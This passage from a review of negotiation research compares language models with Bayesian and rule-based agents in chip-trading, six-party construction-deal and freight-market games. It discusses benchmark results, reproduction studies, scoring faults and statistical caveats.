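| People | $1.21 | 1.04 | $1.83 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | $0.44 | 1.77 | $0.35 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $0.33 | 1.39 | $0.53 | 1.08 |

People tended to offer one chip for one chip, which Qian and colleagues read as a sign of fairness. GPT-4o gave away far more chips than it received in the offers that others accepted. Chip counts are only a rough measure of generosity, since giving ten chips you value at 20 cents each for five you value at 90 cents each is a good trade. But GPT-4o also gained less money, earning an average of 44 cents per accepted offer, about a third of what people earned.

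Gemini sometimes proposed trades that lost it money, despite instructions in its prompt never to do so. In the two-color game, its accepted offers lost it about 30 cents on average.

Qian and colleagues call the Bayesian agents' strategy "value-extractive", which fits the refused offers, where the agents asked for noticeably more chips than they gave. The accepted offers were closer to even. In those, the Bayesian agents gave 0.94 chips for each one they requested and people gave 1.04, yet the Bayesian agents gained more than twice as much per trade. That difference is too large to come from slightly tougher terms alone, and most of it probably comes from trading more chips at once and choosing the right colors. In the earlier example, A gains $4.50 by giving nine green chips for ten red, but only $2.00 by giving five for five.

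Generosity can also reduce the group's total. Suppose A offers eight green chips for five red, roughly the ratio that GPT-4o favored. A gains 50 cents, and both B and C want the deal. The trade creates $3.50 of surplus if B is chosen at random, but only $1.50 if C is, because C values red chips almost as much as A does. The tougher offer of nine for ten avoided this problem because C turned it down. The generous offer also leaves A with two green chips for the rest of the game. The published results don't show how much trading with the wrong partner, running out of useful chips and trading too little each contributed to GPT-4o's shortfall.

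After the game, many participants said they had tried to maximise profit, while others said they had cooperated or focused on particular colors. None of these reported strategies correlated with how well the participants did.

### Regret in hindsight

To compare decisions as well as totals, Qian and colleagues checked whether a better move turned up later in the game. They recorded no regret if none did, forced regret if an earlier trade prevented the player from making the better move, and unforced regret if the player could have made it but didn't.

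In an example three-color game, Player 1 begins by offering nine blue chips for nine red. Player 3 values blue at $0.30 and red at $0.10, so it accepts and gains $1.80. On the next turn, Player 2 offers ten blue chips for ten red, which would have been worth $2.00 to Player 3. But Player 3 has only one red chip left, so its earlier acceptance counts as forced regret.

On turn seven, Player 1 offers two green chips for three blue. Player 2 values blue chips at $0.30 each and would gain 10 cents. It has the chips but declines, and it never makes up the difference, so this is unforced regret. On turn eight, Player 2 gives six red chips, which it values at $0.60 each, for eight green ones. It gains 40 cents and no better opportunity follows, so there is no regret.

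By this measure, most of the Bayesian agents' offers were the best they could have made. People and language models passed up better options more often. GPT-4o often committed its chips early and then couldn't take a better trade.

A choice that produces regret can still have been reasonable. Player 3 had no way of knowing that a better offer was coming, so taking $1.80 immediately seems sensible. If it had refused, the other players might also have made different offers afterwards. The Bayesian agents have a built-in advantage on this measure because they never decline a trade that would benefit them, so they can't incur regret by declining one.

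The analysis also excludes trades that lost a player money, because the researchers couldn't tell whether these were errors or attempts to signal something. This is reasonable, but it removes Gemini's loss-making offers, which are among the likeliest errors in the experiment. The paper also contradicts itself, because a footnote rules out classifying offers as unforced regret, while the main text reports a good deal of unforced regret among the people and models who made them.

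### How far the Bayesian agents' lead carries

The Bayesian agents' beliefs about their opponents were unusually accurate. They knew the range the values came from, and they predicted that other players would accept any profitable trade. This prediction was always right because they played only against copies of themselves.

The agent would sometimes misjudge people and have trouble recovering. Suppose B, who values red chips at $0.20, refuses nine green chips for ten red because A seems to gain more from the trade. A would conclude that B values red at $0.45 or more and assign zero probability to the true value. It could then never correct the mistake, however B behaved afterwards. Qian and colleagues see no reason to expect the agent's success to carry over to real negotiations, particularly repeated ones that depend on trust.

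Each group also contained only one type of player, so the results can't show which type would win in a mixed group. A Bayesian agent playing with two copies of GPT-4o would probably gain a lot from their generosity. Qian and colleagues warn that tougher opponents could exploit models like these, but they did not run such a game.

The experiment's biggest gap, as a comparison with structured heuristics in general, is that it didn't test a simple trading rule. The Bayesian agent is an optimiser that recalculates thousands of possibilities after every response. A much cruder program could offer ten of the chips it values least for ten of the chips it values most, and accept any trade that made it better off. In the example, A would then offer ten green chips for ten red, B would accept, and the group would gain $7.00, the same as with the Bayesian agent. One example proves little, but without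 a baseline like this, we can't tell how much of the Bayesian agents' lead came from learning about the other players and how much came from making big trades and never refusing a gain.

(There is some doubt about the Bayesian games themselves. The pseudocode in the appendix has pairs of agents trading until no beneficial trade remains, rather than taking turns for nine offers. The published charts do stop at turn nine, so the difference may lie only in how the appendix presents the method.)

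The ban on conversation probably hurt the language models' results somewhat as well. In an open chat, A could have asked who wanted to get rid of red chips, and B could have answered. But the models might have used that freedom badly, for example by revealing their chip values to players who kept quiet about their own.

### Newer models in the same game

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are now old models. Qian and colleagues also tried two newer but smaller ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, and report in a footnote that these "could not reliably propose valid trades". The appendix instead describes trades that were valid but far too small. About 90% of the two models' offers swapped one chip for one chip of another color, with almost no gain for the model making the offer. With nine offers in a game, a group that trades one chip at a time can move at most nine chips in each direction. Telling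 the models in the prompt that they could trade more than one chip at a time helped only slightly.

In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers got much better results from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the four-color game. They gave it two sample trades, advised it to avoid very small offers, and let it reason before answering. Groups of three copies reached 59.5% of the bound, compared with 53.7% for people in the original experiment and 73% for the Bayesian agents. Because of the sample trades, the model was no longer negotiating zero-shot, and the study doesn't separate their effect from that of the advice or the reasoning. Still, a model that had looked almost incapable of playing now did at least as well as people, so much of its earlier failure seems to have come from behavior that the right setup could correct.

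Whether it beat people is less certain. Zhu and colleagues call the difference significant, but they report a margin of 2.4 points on each average. If those margins are standard errors, the lead of 5.8 points is less than twice the standard error of the difference, which would usually fall just short of significance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, did slightly better in simulations, but it took more than 40 seconds to respond, too long for a live game with 60-second turns.

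In the same study, 243 people in 81 groups of three played three games with help from the model, which took a different form in each game. An "Advisor" suggested moves, a "Coach" commented on the player's own plan, and a "Delegate" moved on the player's behalf. Players could choose on each turn whether to use the help. With the Delegate available, groups gained 8.4 points more of the bound than the people in the original experiment. This result was significant on its own (p = 0.033) but not after the researchers corrected for testing three forms of help (p = 0.10). The improvement with the Advisor or Coach was smaller and could easily have been chance.

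Trade size seems to have mattered here too. People's offers involved about 12 or 13 chips when the model helped and about 10 when they worked alone. When people changed the Advisor's suggestions, they made the trade smaller more often than larger.

In the Delegate games, players who never let the Delegate make an offer gained 21.8% of the bound each, while those who did gained 20.1%. Players in the original human games gained 17.9%. So people who bargained for themselves may have benefited from the model's offers at least as much as the people who used it. But players chose whether to delegate, and good bargainers may be more likely to bargain for themselves.

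No leading model of 2026 played against the Bayesian agent in these games. Such a match would not be hard to arrange, because Qian and colleagues released the game on an open-source platform. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian and Tsai, 2025) describes how researchers can use the platform to run live experiments with people, language models or both.

In the newest study to use data from the game, *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how closely language models can imitate people. They had models stand in for the participants and compared the spread of surplus in the simulated and human groups. On their scale, 0 means no closer to people than random legal moves, and 100 means about as close as a second sample of people would be. In four-color games, the models scored 40.5 with no description of the person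 they were imitating. The score rose to 77.5 when the researchers added a rating of how strongly each simulated player favored large trades, taken from people who had played with two or three colors. A full profile of up to twenty traits reached only 53.1. A model that found better trades than people do would also score low, so the low score without a description does not mean that the models bargained badly.

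## Six-party role-play benchmarks and their baselines

In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2024) had six language models play the parties to a dispute over a construction project. Unlike the players in the chip game, the models could talk to each other as they tried to reach a deal. GPT-4 beat a simple bargaining rule run in the same games. This is the main published result against the view that language models generally fall short of structured heuristics, but two student teams at the University of Amsterdam have since rerun the experiments, and their findings considerably weaken that evidence.

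### From a classroom exercise to a benchmark

The base game comes from Harborco, an exercise for teaching negotiation that Susskind (1985) described in *Scorable Games*. In MIT OpenCourseWare's summary, *Harborco*, a consortium needs a federal license to build a deepwater port. The licensing agency wants the support of at least four of the five other parties: environmentalists, labor unions, other ports in the region, a federal coastal department and the state's governor. The scoring gives the most credit to a deal that all six parties accept.

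Under the class rules in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Negotiation and Dispute Resolution in the Public Sector* (2021), only the consortium can propose a package, and the group votes after 15, 40 and 85 minutes. Because students try to do as well as possible for themselves, one might reject an acceptable package in the first vote, hoping for a better one later.

Abdelnabi and colleagues kept the exercise's scores and minimums but replaced the port with a sports complex. A company proposes the project, and a government department would help pay for it. The other four parties include an environmental group, a labor union, and nearby cities that fear losing tourists. The six parties must settle five issues, such as whether to build on land or water and how much to compensate the other cities. Each issue has three to five options, for a total of 720 possible deals. Each party has its own secret scores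 for the options, worth at most 100 points per deal, and a secret threshold, which is its reservation value.

The company opens with the deal it likes best. The agents then speak one at a time for 24 rounds, in an order the program reshuffles after every six turns. On its turn, an agent sees the last six messages, its own scores, and the private plan it wrote on its previous turn, and either supports an earlier deal or suggests another. After the last round, the company makes a final proposal. The talks succeed if this proposal meets at least five of the six thresholds, including those of the company and the department. Abdelnabi and colleagues count 55 deals out of 720 that pass this test, and 12 that meet all six thresholds.

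A program votes on the final proposal in place of the agents, accepting for every party whose threshold it meets. The standard instructions also tell the agents to look for balanced deals and to prefer any deal above their threshold to no deal. Both changes probably make the game easier than the classroom version, where people can hold out for more.

### A rule that stops once it has enough

The deal-improvement rule needs no conversation. It starts from a random deal and works like this:

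1. A party checks whether the deal meets its threshold. If not, it takes the issue that matters most to it and switches to its favorite option.
2. If the deal still falls short, the party does the same with its next most important issue, and so on until the deal reaches its threshold or it has nothing left to improve.
3. The next party takes over the changed deal and follows the same steps.
4. The company goes last, and its version is the final deal.

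Each party considers only its own scores and stops changing the deal once it meets its threshold, so it often leaves much of the others' work unchanged. The rule fails when a later party's changes push an earlier one back below its threshold, because the procedure doesn't check for this.

Here are Abdelnabi and colleagues' results for the base game.

| Negotiator | At least five thresholds met | All six met |
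|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81% | 33% |
| Llama 2 70B | 76% | 19% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65% | 17% |
| Llama-3 70B | 60% | 21% |
| Gemini Pro | 45% | 0% |
| Deal-improvement rule | 37% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20% | 8% |
| GPT-4, told to propose random deals | 10% | 3% |
| One deal drawn at random | 8% | 2% |

GPT-4 found an acceptable deal more than twice as often as the rule, and several open-weight models beat the rule too. But when a deal had to satisfy all six parties, GPT-4 was only five points ahead of the rule, and Llama-3 70B was seven points behind it.

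In every run, the company played by GPT-4 proposed an acceptable deal at some point, but in about a fifth of runs it later dropped that deal and ended with one that failed. A vote during the negotiation, as in the classroom, might have secured those deals.

The percentages for the models and the rule measure slightly different things, however. For the models, they are shares of about 20 runs. (GPT-4's 81% can't come from exactly 20 runs, but 17 out of 21 would give it.) For the rule, Abdelnabi and colleagues tried many starting deals and orders, then calculated what share of the resulting deals passed, counting each different deal once no matter how often it came up.

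Suppose 80 of 100 runs end in the same good deal and the other 20 end in four different bad ones. The rule succeeds in 80% of runs, but this method counts each distinct deal once, so it gives the rule a score of 20%. The score would be too high if the bad deals came up more often than the good ones. Without knowing how often each deal came up, we can't tell whether 37% is too low or too high.

### What the prompt contributed

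GPT-4's 81% also depended on a carefully chosen prompt. Abdelnabi and colleagues tried six versions on the base game, with different combinations of reasoning steps. These could include scoring the earlier deals, inferring what the other agents wanted, listing three candidate deals, choosing one, and writing a plan for the next turn.

With none of these steps, GPT-4 met five thresholds in 25% of runs, less often than the rule did, and never met all six. With all of the steps, it met five in only 15% of runs, because agents tended to pick whichever deal scored highest for themselves. The best version left out scoring the earlier deals and listing candidates. Also removing the step of inferring what others wanted lowered the success rate from 81% to 60%.

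GPT-4 still had no training or sample games, so it counts as a zero-shot negotiator, with a light scaffold that carried its plans from turn to turn. But trying six prompts on a game and reporting the best result slightly overstates the model's ability. The chosen prompt's results on other games are a fairer test. Abdelnabi and colleagues had a language model help write three new games about other construction projects, and GPT-4's lead over the rule was much smaller in these: 65% against 46%, 70% against 62%, and 86% against 79%. With about 20 runs per game, luck could explain any one of these leads.

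GPT-4 also struggled as acceptable deals became rarer. When the researchers raised the thresholds in the base game until only 17 deals met them, GPT-4 found one of those deals in 30% of runs. They did not report how the rule performed on this harder version.

### Greedy parties and saboteurs

In some runs, Abdelnabi and colleagues made one or more agents greedy by telling them to get as much as they could for themselves while still aiming for a deal. GPT-4's success rate fell from 81% to 57% when one of the parties that wanted limits on the project was greedy. It fell to 27% when the company was greedy, about the same as when all six agents were (26%).

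The company's role mattered just as much when models of different strength negotiated together. The success rate was 50% when GPT-3.5 played the company and GPT-4 played everyone else, and 62% when GPT-3.5 played the company's natural allies instead.

Other runs included a saboteur, an agent that preferred no deal and tried to isolate one of the other parties. These runs succeeded only if the deal met the thresholds of all five other parties. GPT-4 reached such a deal in 63% of runs when the saboteur chose its target and in 58% when the researchers chose it.

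When Carrasco Pollo and colleagues repeated these tests with newer models, a greedy company still did harm, but other effects did not replicate. A greedy environmental group raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 55% to 80%, and Qwen2.5-72B's from 85% to 95%. A saboteur did not change Qwen2.5-72B's success rate, although the named victim still ended up with a lower score. A saboteur can only do damage by influencing the company's final proposal, so the company may have taken little account of the other parties.

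### One model with nobody to talk to

García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, tested whether the company needed the other five agents at all. According to the game's description, the Environmental League fears for the local dolphins and sea lions, and the other cities want compensation. The company can therefore guess that the League will oppose permanent damage and that the cities won't accept zero. Similarly, Abdelnabi and colleagues had found that, before any discussion, GPT-4 correctly guessed the other parties' favorite options 61% of the time.

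García and colleagues gave the company's role to a single model and removed the other parties. In one version, the model saw the opening deal, reasoned once and made its final proposal. In another, it reconsidered its own proposal over six rounds. The table shows how often the final deal met at least five of the six thresholds and how often it met all six.

| Setup | GPT-4o mini, five | GPT-4o mini, six | Qwen 2.5 32B, five | Qwen 2.5 32B, six |
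|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six agents in discussion | 80% | 0% | 60% | 30% |
| One agent, six rounds alone | 80% | 0% | Yes | No |
| One agent, one answer | 90% | 0% | Yes | No |

(Qwen gave the same answer every time when it worked alone, so it has a single result rather than a percentage.)

García and colleagues ran each model only ten times, so GPT-4o mini's 80% and 90% represent eight and nine successes. A difference of one success doesn't show that either setup is better, but ten runs are too few to rule out a moderate advantage for one of them. Still, the discussion is probably not essential, since the model succeeded nine times out of ten with nobody to talk to.

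Discussion may help more in finding a deal that suits everyone. Six copies of Qwen found such a deal in three of ten runs, while the lone copy never did. The prompt also mattered. With a prompt that included all the reasoning steps, GPT-4o mini met five thresholds in 30% of runs when it worked alone and 70% in discussion. Qwen did so in every run in both setups.

García and colleagues conclude that the benchmark mainly measures how well a model infers a compromise from the rules and follows the required format. Inferring a compromise from a description is useful, and the structured heuristics in this comparison, such as MiCRO, can't do it. But it is closer to preparing for a negotiation than to negotiating. The agent that plays the environmental group has no vote to withhold, so it can't gain anything by refusing to concede unless it persuades the company.

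García and colleagues also argue that, because 62 of the 77 acceptable deals in the base game are Pareto-efficient, a group that has an acceptable deal has no reason to look for a better one. (They count 77 acceptable deals rather than 55 because they corrected what they describe as a bug. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues still count 55.) This criticism seems to go too far, because two Pareto-efficient deals can have very different totals, as X-Low and Y-High did. By García and colleagues' own figures, the parties' average score ranges from 51.5 to 69.8 points across the acceptable deals in the base game, and from 54.2 to 85.7 in the third of the new games. A group could gain a lot by finding one of the better deals, but the benchmark's success rate doesn't measure that gain.

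### A second version of the rule

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tried to rebuild the deal-improvement rule but could not match its published scores. They had no access to the original code, and the rule's description doesn't clearly define which issue matters most to a party.

In the site-and-price example, the group got either all of the attainable surplus or a third of it, depending on which issue B changed first. If an issue's importance is the highest score it can give B, the site and the price tie, because B's favorite option on each is worth 50 points. If importance is the most B could gain by switching, the site comes first, because B gains 40 points by changing the site and 30 by changing the price.

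The team avoided the problem by having each party go through the issues in random order, and otherwise followed the procedure as described. The table compares both versions of the rule with Abdelnabi and colleagues' results for GPT-4. In each cell, the first figure is for meeting at least five thresholds and the second is for meeting all six.

| Game | GPT-4 | Original rule | Random-order rule |
|---|---|---|---|
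| Base | 81% / 33% | 37% / 28% | 63% / 47% |
| Game 1 | 65% / 10% | 46% / 22% | 79% / 70% |
| Game 2 | 70% / 40% | 62% / 20% | 68% / 58% |
| Game 3 | 86% / 81% | 79% / 28% | 83% / 82% |

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues call the two versions comparable, but in Game 1 the share of deals that suited everyone rose from 22% with a considered order to 70% with a random one. The reason is unclear, and the two programs may also differ in other ways.

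GPT-4's advantage mostly disappears against the random-order rule. On five thresholds, GPT-4 is well ahead in the base game (81% to 63%), about level in Games 2 and 3, and 14 points behind in Game 1. On all six thresholds, the rule is ahead in every game. Most of these differences could be due to chance. With about 20 runs, GPT-4's 81% is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 60% to 92%, a range that includes the rule's 63%. But chance can't plausibly explain the six-threshold result in Game 1, where GPT-4 succeeds in 10% of runs and the rule in 70%.

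The original result therefore shows only that GPT-4, with a prompt chosen on the base game, clearly beat one version of the rule at satisfying five of the six parties in that game. A slightly different but equally simple rule did about as well as GPT-4 overall and better at satisfying all six parties. But these results don't show that GPT-4 is generally worse, since it roughly matched the better rule in three of the four games when a deal had to meet only five parties' thresholds.

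Carrasco Pollo and colleagues do not think beating a rule should be the main goal. They note that it is easy to write a program that solves these games, and that the harder question is how models handle deception and the strategic withholding of information. Their point about negotiation is fair, but agents without a vote have few chances to show these skills.

### Scoring faults and unstable rankings

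Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also found two faults in the program that scored the games. It lowered the company's threshold by 10 points in every run, although under the instructions the company earned 10 bonus points only if everyone agreed. And when the company's final message contained no readable deal, the program used the company's last readable one. Both faults can make success rates too high. The first may have raised GPT-4's published scores, but the second probably affected them less because GPT-4 followed the required format well.

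Weaker models also sometimes omitted the markers around their public answer, which made the program send their entire output, including private notes, to the other agents. This formatting error caused most of the leaks of confidential scores that Carrasco Pollo and colleagues saw. After they fixed it, Qwen 2.5 7B's success rate fell from 65% to 44%, though two of the six models they rechecked improved.

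García and colleagues found a related fault in the program, which searched the public message for option codes such as "A2". A model that described a good deal in ordinary words could therefore fail.

Four models have success rates in both reproductions, which gives some idea of how stable the scores are. These are the base-game results before the formatting fix, again for five thresholds and for all six.

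| Model | García and colleagues, 10 runs | Carrasco Pollo and colleagues, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 80% / 0% | 55% / 5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70% / 10% | 60% / 0% |
| Phi-4 | 30% / 0% | 25% / 5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30% / 10% | 65% / 25% |

Small samples or each team's changes to the code could explain differences like these. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also compressed the larger downloadable models to fit their hardware. Whatever the reason, a gap of 20 points between two models on this benchmark is weak evidence that one negotiates better.

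Carrasco Pollo and colleagues go further and doubt that the benchmark can rank models objectively. In the base game, Mistral-Small met five thresholds in 80% of runs, compared with 55% for GPT-4o mini. The ranking reversed in Game 3, where Mistral-Small failed every time and GPT-4o mini again scored 55%. The games are also less varied than they seem, since all five original scenarios are construction projects, as are ten more that the team generated with the benchmark's own prompt.

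They also warn that the choice of prompt could reverse a ranking. GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5% to 65% across sixteen prompts, and it did best with the prompt that had no reasoning steps, which had worked poorly for GPT-4. But its ranking against Qwen2.5-72B depended on the measure of success rather than the prompt. Under all sixteen prompts, Qwen beat GPT-4o mini on five thresholds, while GPT-4o mini matched or beat Qwen on all six thresholds.

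### Reasoning models, and a version with real votes

The strongest results on the base game come from two models trained to reason using the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found that the version based on Qwen met five thresholds in 95% of runs and all six in 55%. The version based on Llama did so in 90% and 65%. Both clearly beat the random-order rule's 63% on five thresholds, but their leads over its 47% on all six could be due to chance.

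The original finding therefore holds for stronger models, at least in the base game. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues did not report results for these models in Game 1, where the rule had its biggest advantage over GPT-4. We also don't know whether the models needed the discussion or could have done as well alone. Newer models may also have done better because their training data included Harborco, a decades-old teaching exercise, or the benchmark's public code.

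Nobody appears to have published results for the leading models of 2026 on the original games. The nearest test is in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a related game and runs it with fast, inexpensive versions of recent models. Five parties negotiate over five issues for up to 15 rounds, taking turns to propose. The others vote on every proposal, which needs the support of four of the five parties, counting the proposer.

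One of the five is a saboteur who secretly wants no deal, and in the main setting, two of the honest four have instructions to bargain hard. Every game contains at least one deal that meets the minimums of all four honest parties, who have enough votes to pass it by themselves.

The table gives the results from 200 games per model. The last column follows from the other two.

| Model | Games with a deal | Share of deals that broke a party's own minimum | Games with a sound deal |
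|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini, without reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, with reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% | 81.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% | 94% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, without reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% | 36% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, with reasoning | 47% | 0% | 47% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, with reasoning | 41.5% | 0% | 41.5% |

GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning had the highest deal rate but the fewest sound deals, because in about two thirds of its deals, at least one agent voted for a deal worth less than its own minimum. Agents in Abdelnabi and colleagues' benchmark can't make this mistake, because a program accepts or rejects the final deal for them. The benchmark does record how often agents propose deals below their own minimums, which GPT-4 did in only 1.4% of its proposals with the best prompt.

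Gemini and Grok with reasoning had the opposite problem. They respected their minimums but rejected good deals. As hard bargainers, Gemini turned down 72% of the proposals that met its own minimum, and Grok turned down 81%. Honest agents often proposed a deal that would have satisfied all four of them, but only 9% of these proposals passed with Gemini and 11% with Grok. All of them would have passed if a program had voted for the parties, as in the original benchmark. The agents were partly following instructions to hold out, but they often did so until time ran out and everyone lost.

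Sarker and colleagues had the agents rate one another's trustworthiness after each game, and within a few games most could identify the saboteur. But deal rates did not rise significantly until the researchers also told the agents how to use the ratings. In a second setting, with only one hard bargainer, the ratings and instructions together raised Grok's deal rate from 45.5% to 68.5%.

Sarker and colleagues did not include a rule-based negotiator. It would be easy to add one that voted for any proposal above its minimum and used the deal-improvement rule to make its own proposals. Four such programs would pass the first proposal that satisfied all of them, however the saboteur voted. How often they would make such a proposal within 15 rounds is unknown, so we can't judge whether 94% is good or 47% is bad.

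## A freight-market tournament against rule-based and learned agents

In the six-party games, the language models and the simple rule played separately, so neither could take anything from the other. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) had each language model compete against three purpose-built programs for freight contracts. Most of the models did badly.

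### Sixteen negotiations at once

In this market, shippers have goods to move and carriers move them. Every shipper negotiates with every carrier at the same time, over price alone. The language models played in markets with four agents on each side, so each market had 16 negotiations. Unlike A, B and C in the site-and-price example, the agents don't have to sign a joint deal. The other parties matter here as competitors and as alternative trading partners.

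Each negotiation lasts up to 12 turns, six for each side, with the shipper going first. On its turn, an agent makes an offer, accepts the latest one or walks away. A carrier can never raise its price, and a shipper can never lower its offer. An illegal move ends that negotiation without a deal.

Each route has a reference price, drawn at random between $800 and $3,000, and a carrier can ask for any price within 7.5% of it. On a $2,000 route, that means $1,850 to $2,150. The shipper has only a rough estimate of the reference price. It can pay at most the difference between the sale price of its goods and their cost, typically about $3,000.

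A carrier's score is the price minus the reference price, which is $2,000 on this route, so a deal at $2,050 scores $50 and a deal at $1,950 scores −$50. A shipper's score is the profit left after it pays the carrier. An agent that ends the day with no contract scores 0. A carrier's true reservation value is therefore $2,000, even though the rules let it go down to $1,850. A carrier that treats $1,850 as its minimum will accept deals that are worse than no deal.

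### How the matching stage discards deals

Each agent can have only one contract, so most of the agreed deals can't go ahead. To choose among them, the researchers used a procedure that the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962:

1. Each shipper applies to the carrier that agreed to the lowest price with it.
2. A carrier with several applications provisionally keeps the one with the highest price and turns down the rest.
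3. Each rejected shipper applies to its next-cheapest carrier, which may drop an earlier applicant for it.
4. The process ends when no rejected shipper has anyone left to apply to.

The result is stable, meaning that no shipper and carrier with a discarded deal would both prefer it to what they ended up with.

Suppose two shippers and two carriers agree on these prices for the same route.

| | Carrier K | Carrier L |
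|---|---|---|
| Shipper S | $1,950 | $2,050 |
| Shipper T | $1,980 | $2,060 |

Both shippers apply to K first. K keeps T, which pays more, and S goes to L at $2,050. L earns $70 more than K because it held out for higher prices. But if T were not in the market, S would go to K and L would get nothing. A tough carrier does well when there are enough shippers but risks getting no business when there are too few.

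In the matching, carriers rank deals by price rather than by score, even when the shippers are on different routes, so a carrier prefers $2,900 on a $3,000 route, which scores −$100, to $850 on an $800 route, which scores $50. Some of the carriers' losses may therefore come from the matching and not from their bargaining.

### The three rivals

The simplest of the three programs, called R, follows a fixed concession schedule. As a carrier on the $2,000 route, it opens at $2,105 and then lowers its price in steps, each half the size of the one before. It accepts an offer that reaches its current threshold. On the k-th of its six turns, the threshold is

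θ(k) = m + (b − m)(1 − k/6)²

Here b is the top of the carrier's legal range, and m = w + f(b − w) is a soft minimum slightly above the legal floor w. On its last turn, however, R accepts any offer at or above w.

De Avila-Armenta and colleagues do not publish the value of f, so suppose it is 0.2, which makes m $1,910. On R's third turn, the shipper's latest offer is $1,960. The threshold is 1,910 + 240 × 0.25 = $1,970, so R makes a counteroffer. If the shipper repeats $1,960, R accepts it on the next turn because the threshold has fallen to $1,937. R scores −$40 if the deal survives the matching, but would have scored 0 by walking away.

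With the paper's exponent of 2, this threshold falls quickly at first and slowly towards the end, and more than half of the drop comes in the first two turns. R is therefore closer to a conceder than to a Boulware agent in what it will accept, although the paper describes the threshold as falling slowly at first and quickly towards the end.

OPT2, the second program, is an optimiser. It puts every price on a scale from 0 at the carrier's legal floor to 1 at the top of its range, and writes v(x) for the position of price x on that scale. It then looks for the price with the highest expected value:

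EU(x) = P(x) × v(x) + (1 − P(x)) × C(x)

P(x) is the estimated chance that the shipper accepts x, and C(x) is the estimated value of continuing the talks if it refuses. To estimate P(x), OPT2 fits a straight line to the shipper's past offers, extends it by one turn and adds a cushion ($150 on this route). It assumes a 50% chance of acceptance at the resulting price, and that the chance falls as the price rises.

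Suppose the shipper has offered $1,880, $1,900 and $1,920. The line predicts $1,940 next, and the cushion raises that to $2,090. If continuing the talks is worth 0.3, OPT2's options are as follows.

| OPT2's price | Chance of acceptance | Value if accepted | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,030 | 69% | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| $2,090 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| $2,150 | 31% | 1.00 | 0.52 |

OPT2 would ask for $2,090 or somewhat less, varying the amount randomly to be harder to predict. It would accept only offers worth at least 0.55, which is $2,015. R would settle for $1,970 at the same stage.

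The third program, ML2, learned to imitate OPT2 and was trained only on this game. The researchers recorded several hundred of OPT2's negotiations, then trained one statistical model to reproduce its offers and another to decide when to accept.

### How the language models did

De Avila-Armenta and colleagues tested nine open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each played 40 market days as a carrier and 40 as a shipper, alongside R, OPT2 and ML2. Four programs made up the other side of the market. The models negotiated zero-shot, using a single prompt that stated their price limits and the history of the current negotiation. A light scaffold checked their moves and allowed two retries after an invalid one.

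The table shows how often each agent ended the day with a contract and its average score, counting days without a contract as 0.

| Agent | Contracts as carrier | Carrier score | Contracts as shipper | Shipper score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML2 | 100% | $69 | 99% | $1,118 |
| OPT2 | 100% | $64 | 100% | $1,149 |
| R | 100% | −$61 | 100% | $1,163 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | −$18 | 50% | $3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80% | −$64 | 97% | $462 |
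| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 90% | −$65 | 95% | $380 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | −$113 | 100% | $549 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | −$136 | 60% | $407 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 97% | −$88 | 100% | $585 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | $25 | 97% | $1,264 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | −$21 | 100% | $909 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 3% | $0 | 3% | $4 |

The researchers compared each model with each of the three programs on the same days, separately for the two roles, and corrected for multiple comparisons. Against OPT2 and ML2, the models lost 32 of 36 comparisons significantly, and the other 4 were undecided. Against R, they lost 10 and won 4, and 4 were undecided, but these results depended heavily on the role.

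| Comparison | Lost | Won | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers against OPT2 and ML2 | 16 | 0 | 2 |
| Shippers against OPT2 and ML2 | 16 | 0 | 2 |
| Carriers against R | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Shippers against R | 8 | 0 | 1 |

The shippers' losses were too large to come from slightly weak bargaining. Llama 3.1 8B got a contract every day and still made about $600 less than R. The prices a carrier is allowed to ask span only $300 on a $2,000 route and $450 on the most expensive one, so the model was probably offering more than any carrier could have asked. The rules allow this, since a shipper with a limit of $3,000 can offer $2,800 to a carrier that would have taken $1,900, and it can't lower the offer afterwards.

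Some of the models also had trouble with the format. In one negotiation, DeepSeek-R1 7B tried to accept a deal but attached a price to its acceptance, which the program didn't allow. It made the same mistake three times in a row and forfeited the negotiation. Larger models generally made fewer of these errors. Llama 3.3 70B produced a valid move on its first try 98% of the time as a shipper, but only 68% as a carrier.

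### When failing to trade improves the score

Two of the four wins against R came from models that rarely traded. Llama 3.2 1B had a contract on only 38% of its days as a carrier, and DeepSeek-R1 70B on one day out of 40. R had a contract every day and lost $61 on average. A model that failed to produce a legal move scored 0, which was enough to beat R.

An agent that refused every deal as a carrier would have scored higher than R and eight of the nine language models. The scoring also distorts comparisons between models of different sizes. As carriers, the three smallest models averaged −$49 and the three middle-sized ones −$113, mostly because the smallest more often failed to trade. As shippers, where a missed contract costs about $1,000 in lost profit, the middle-sized models did better than the smallest.

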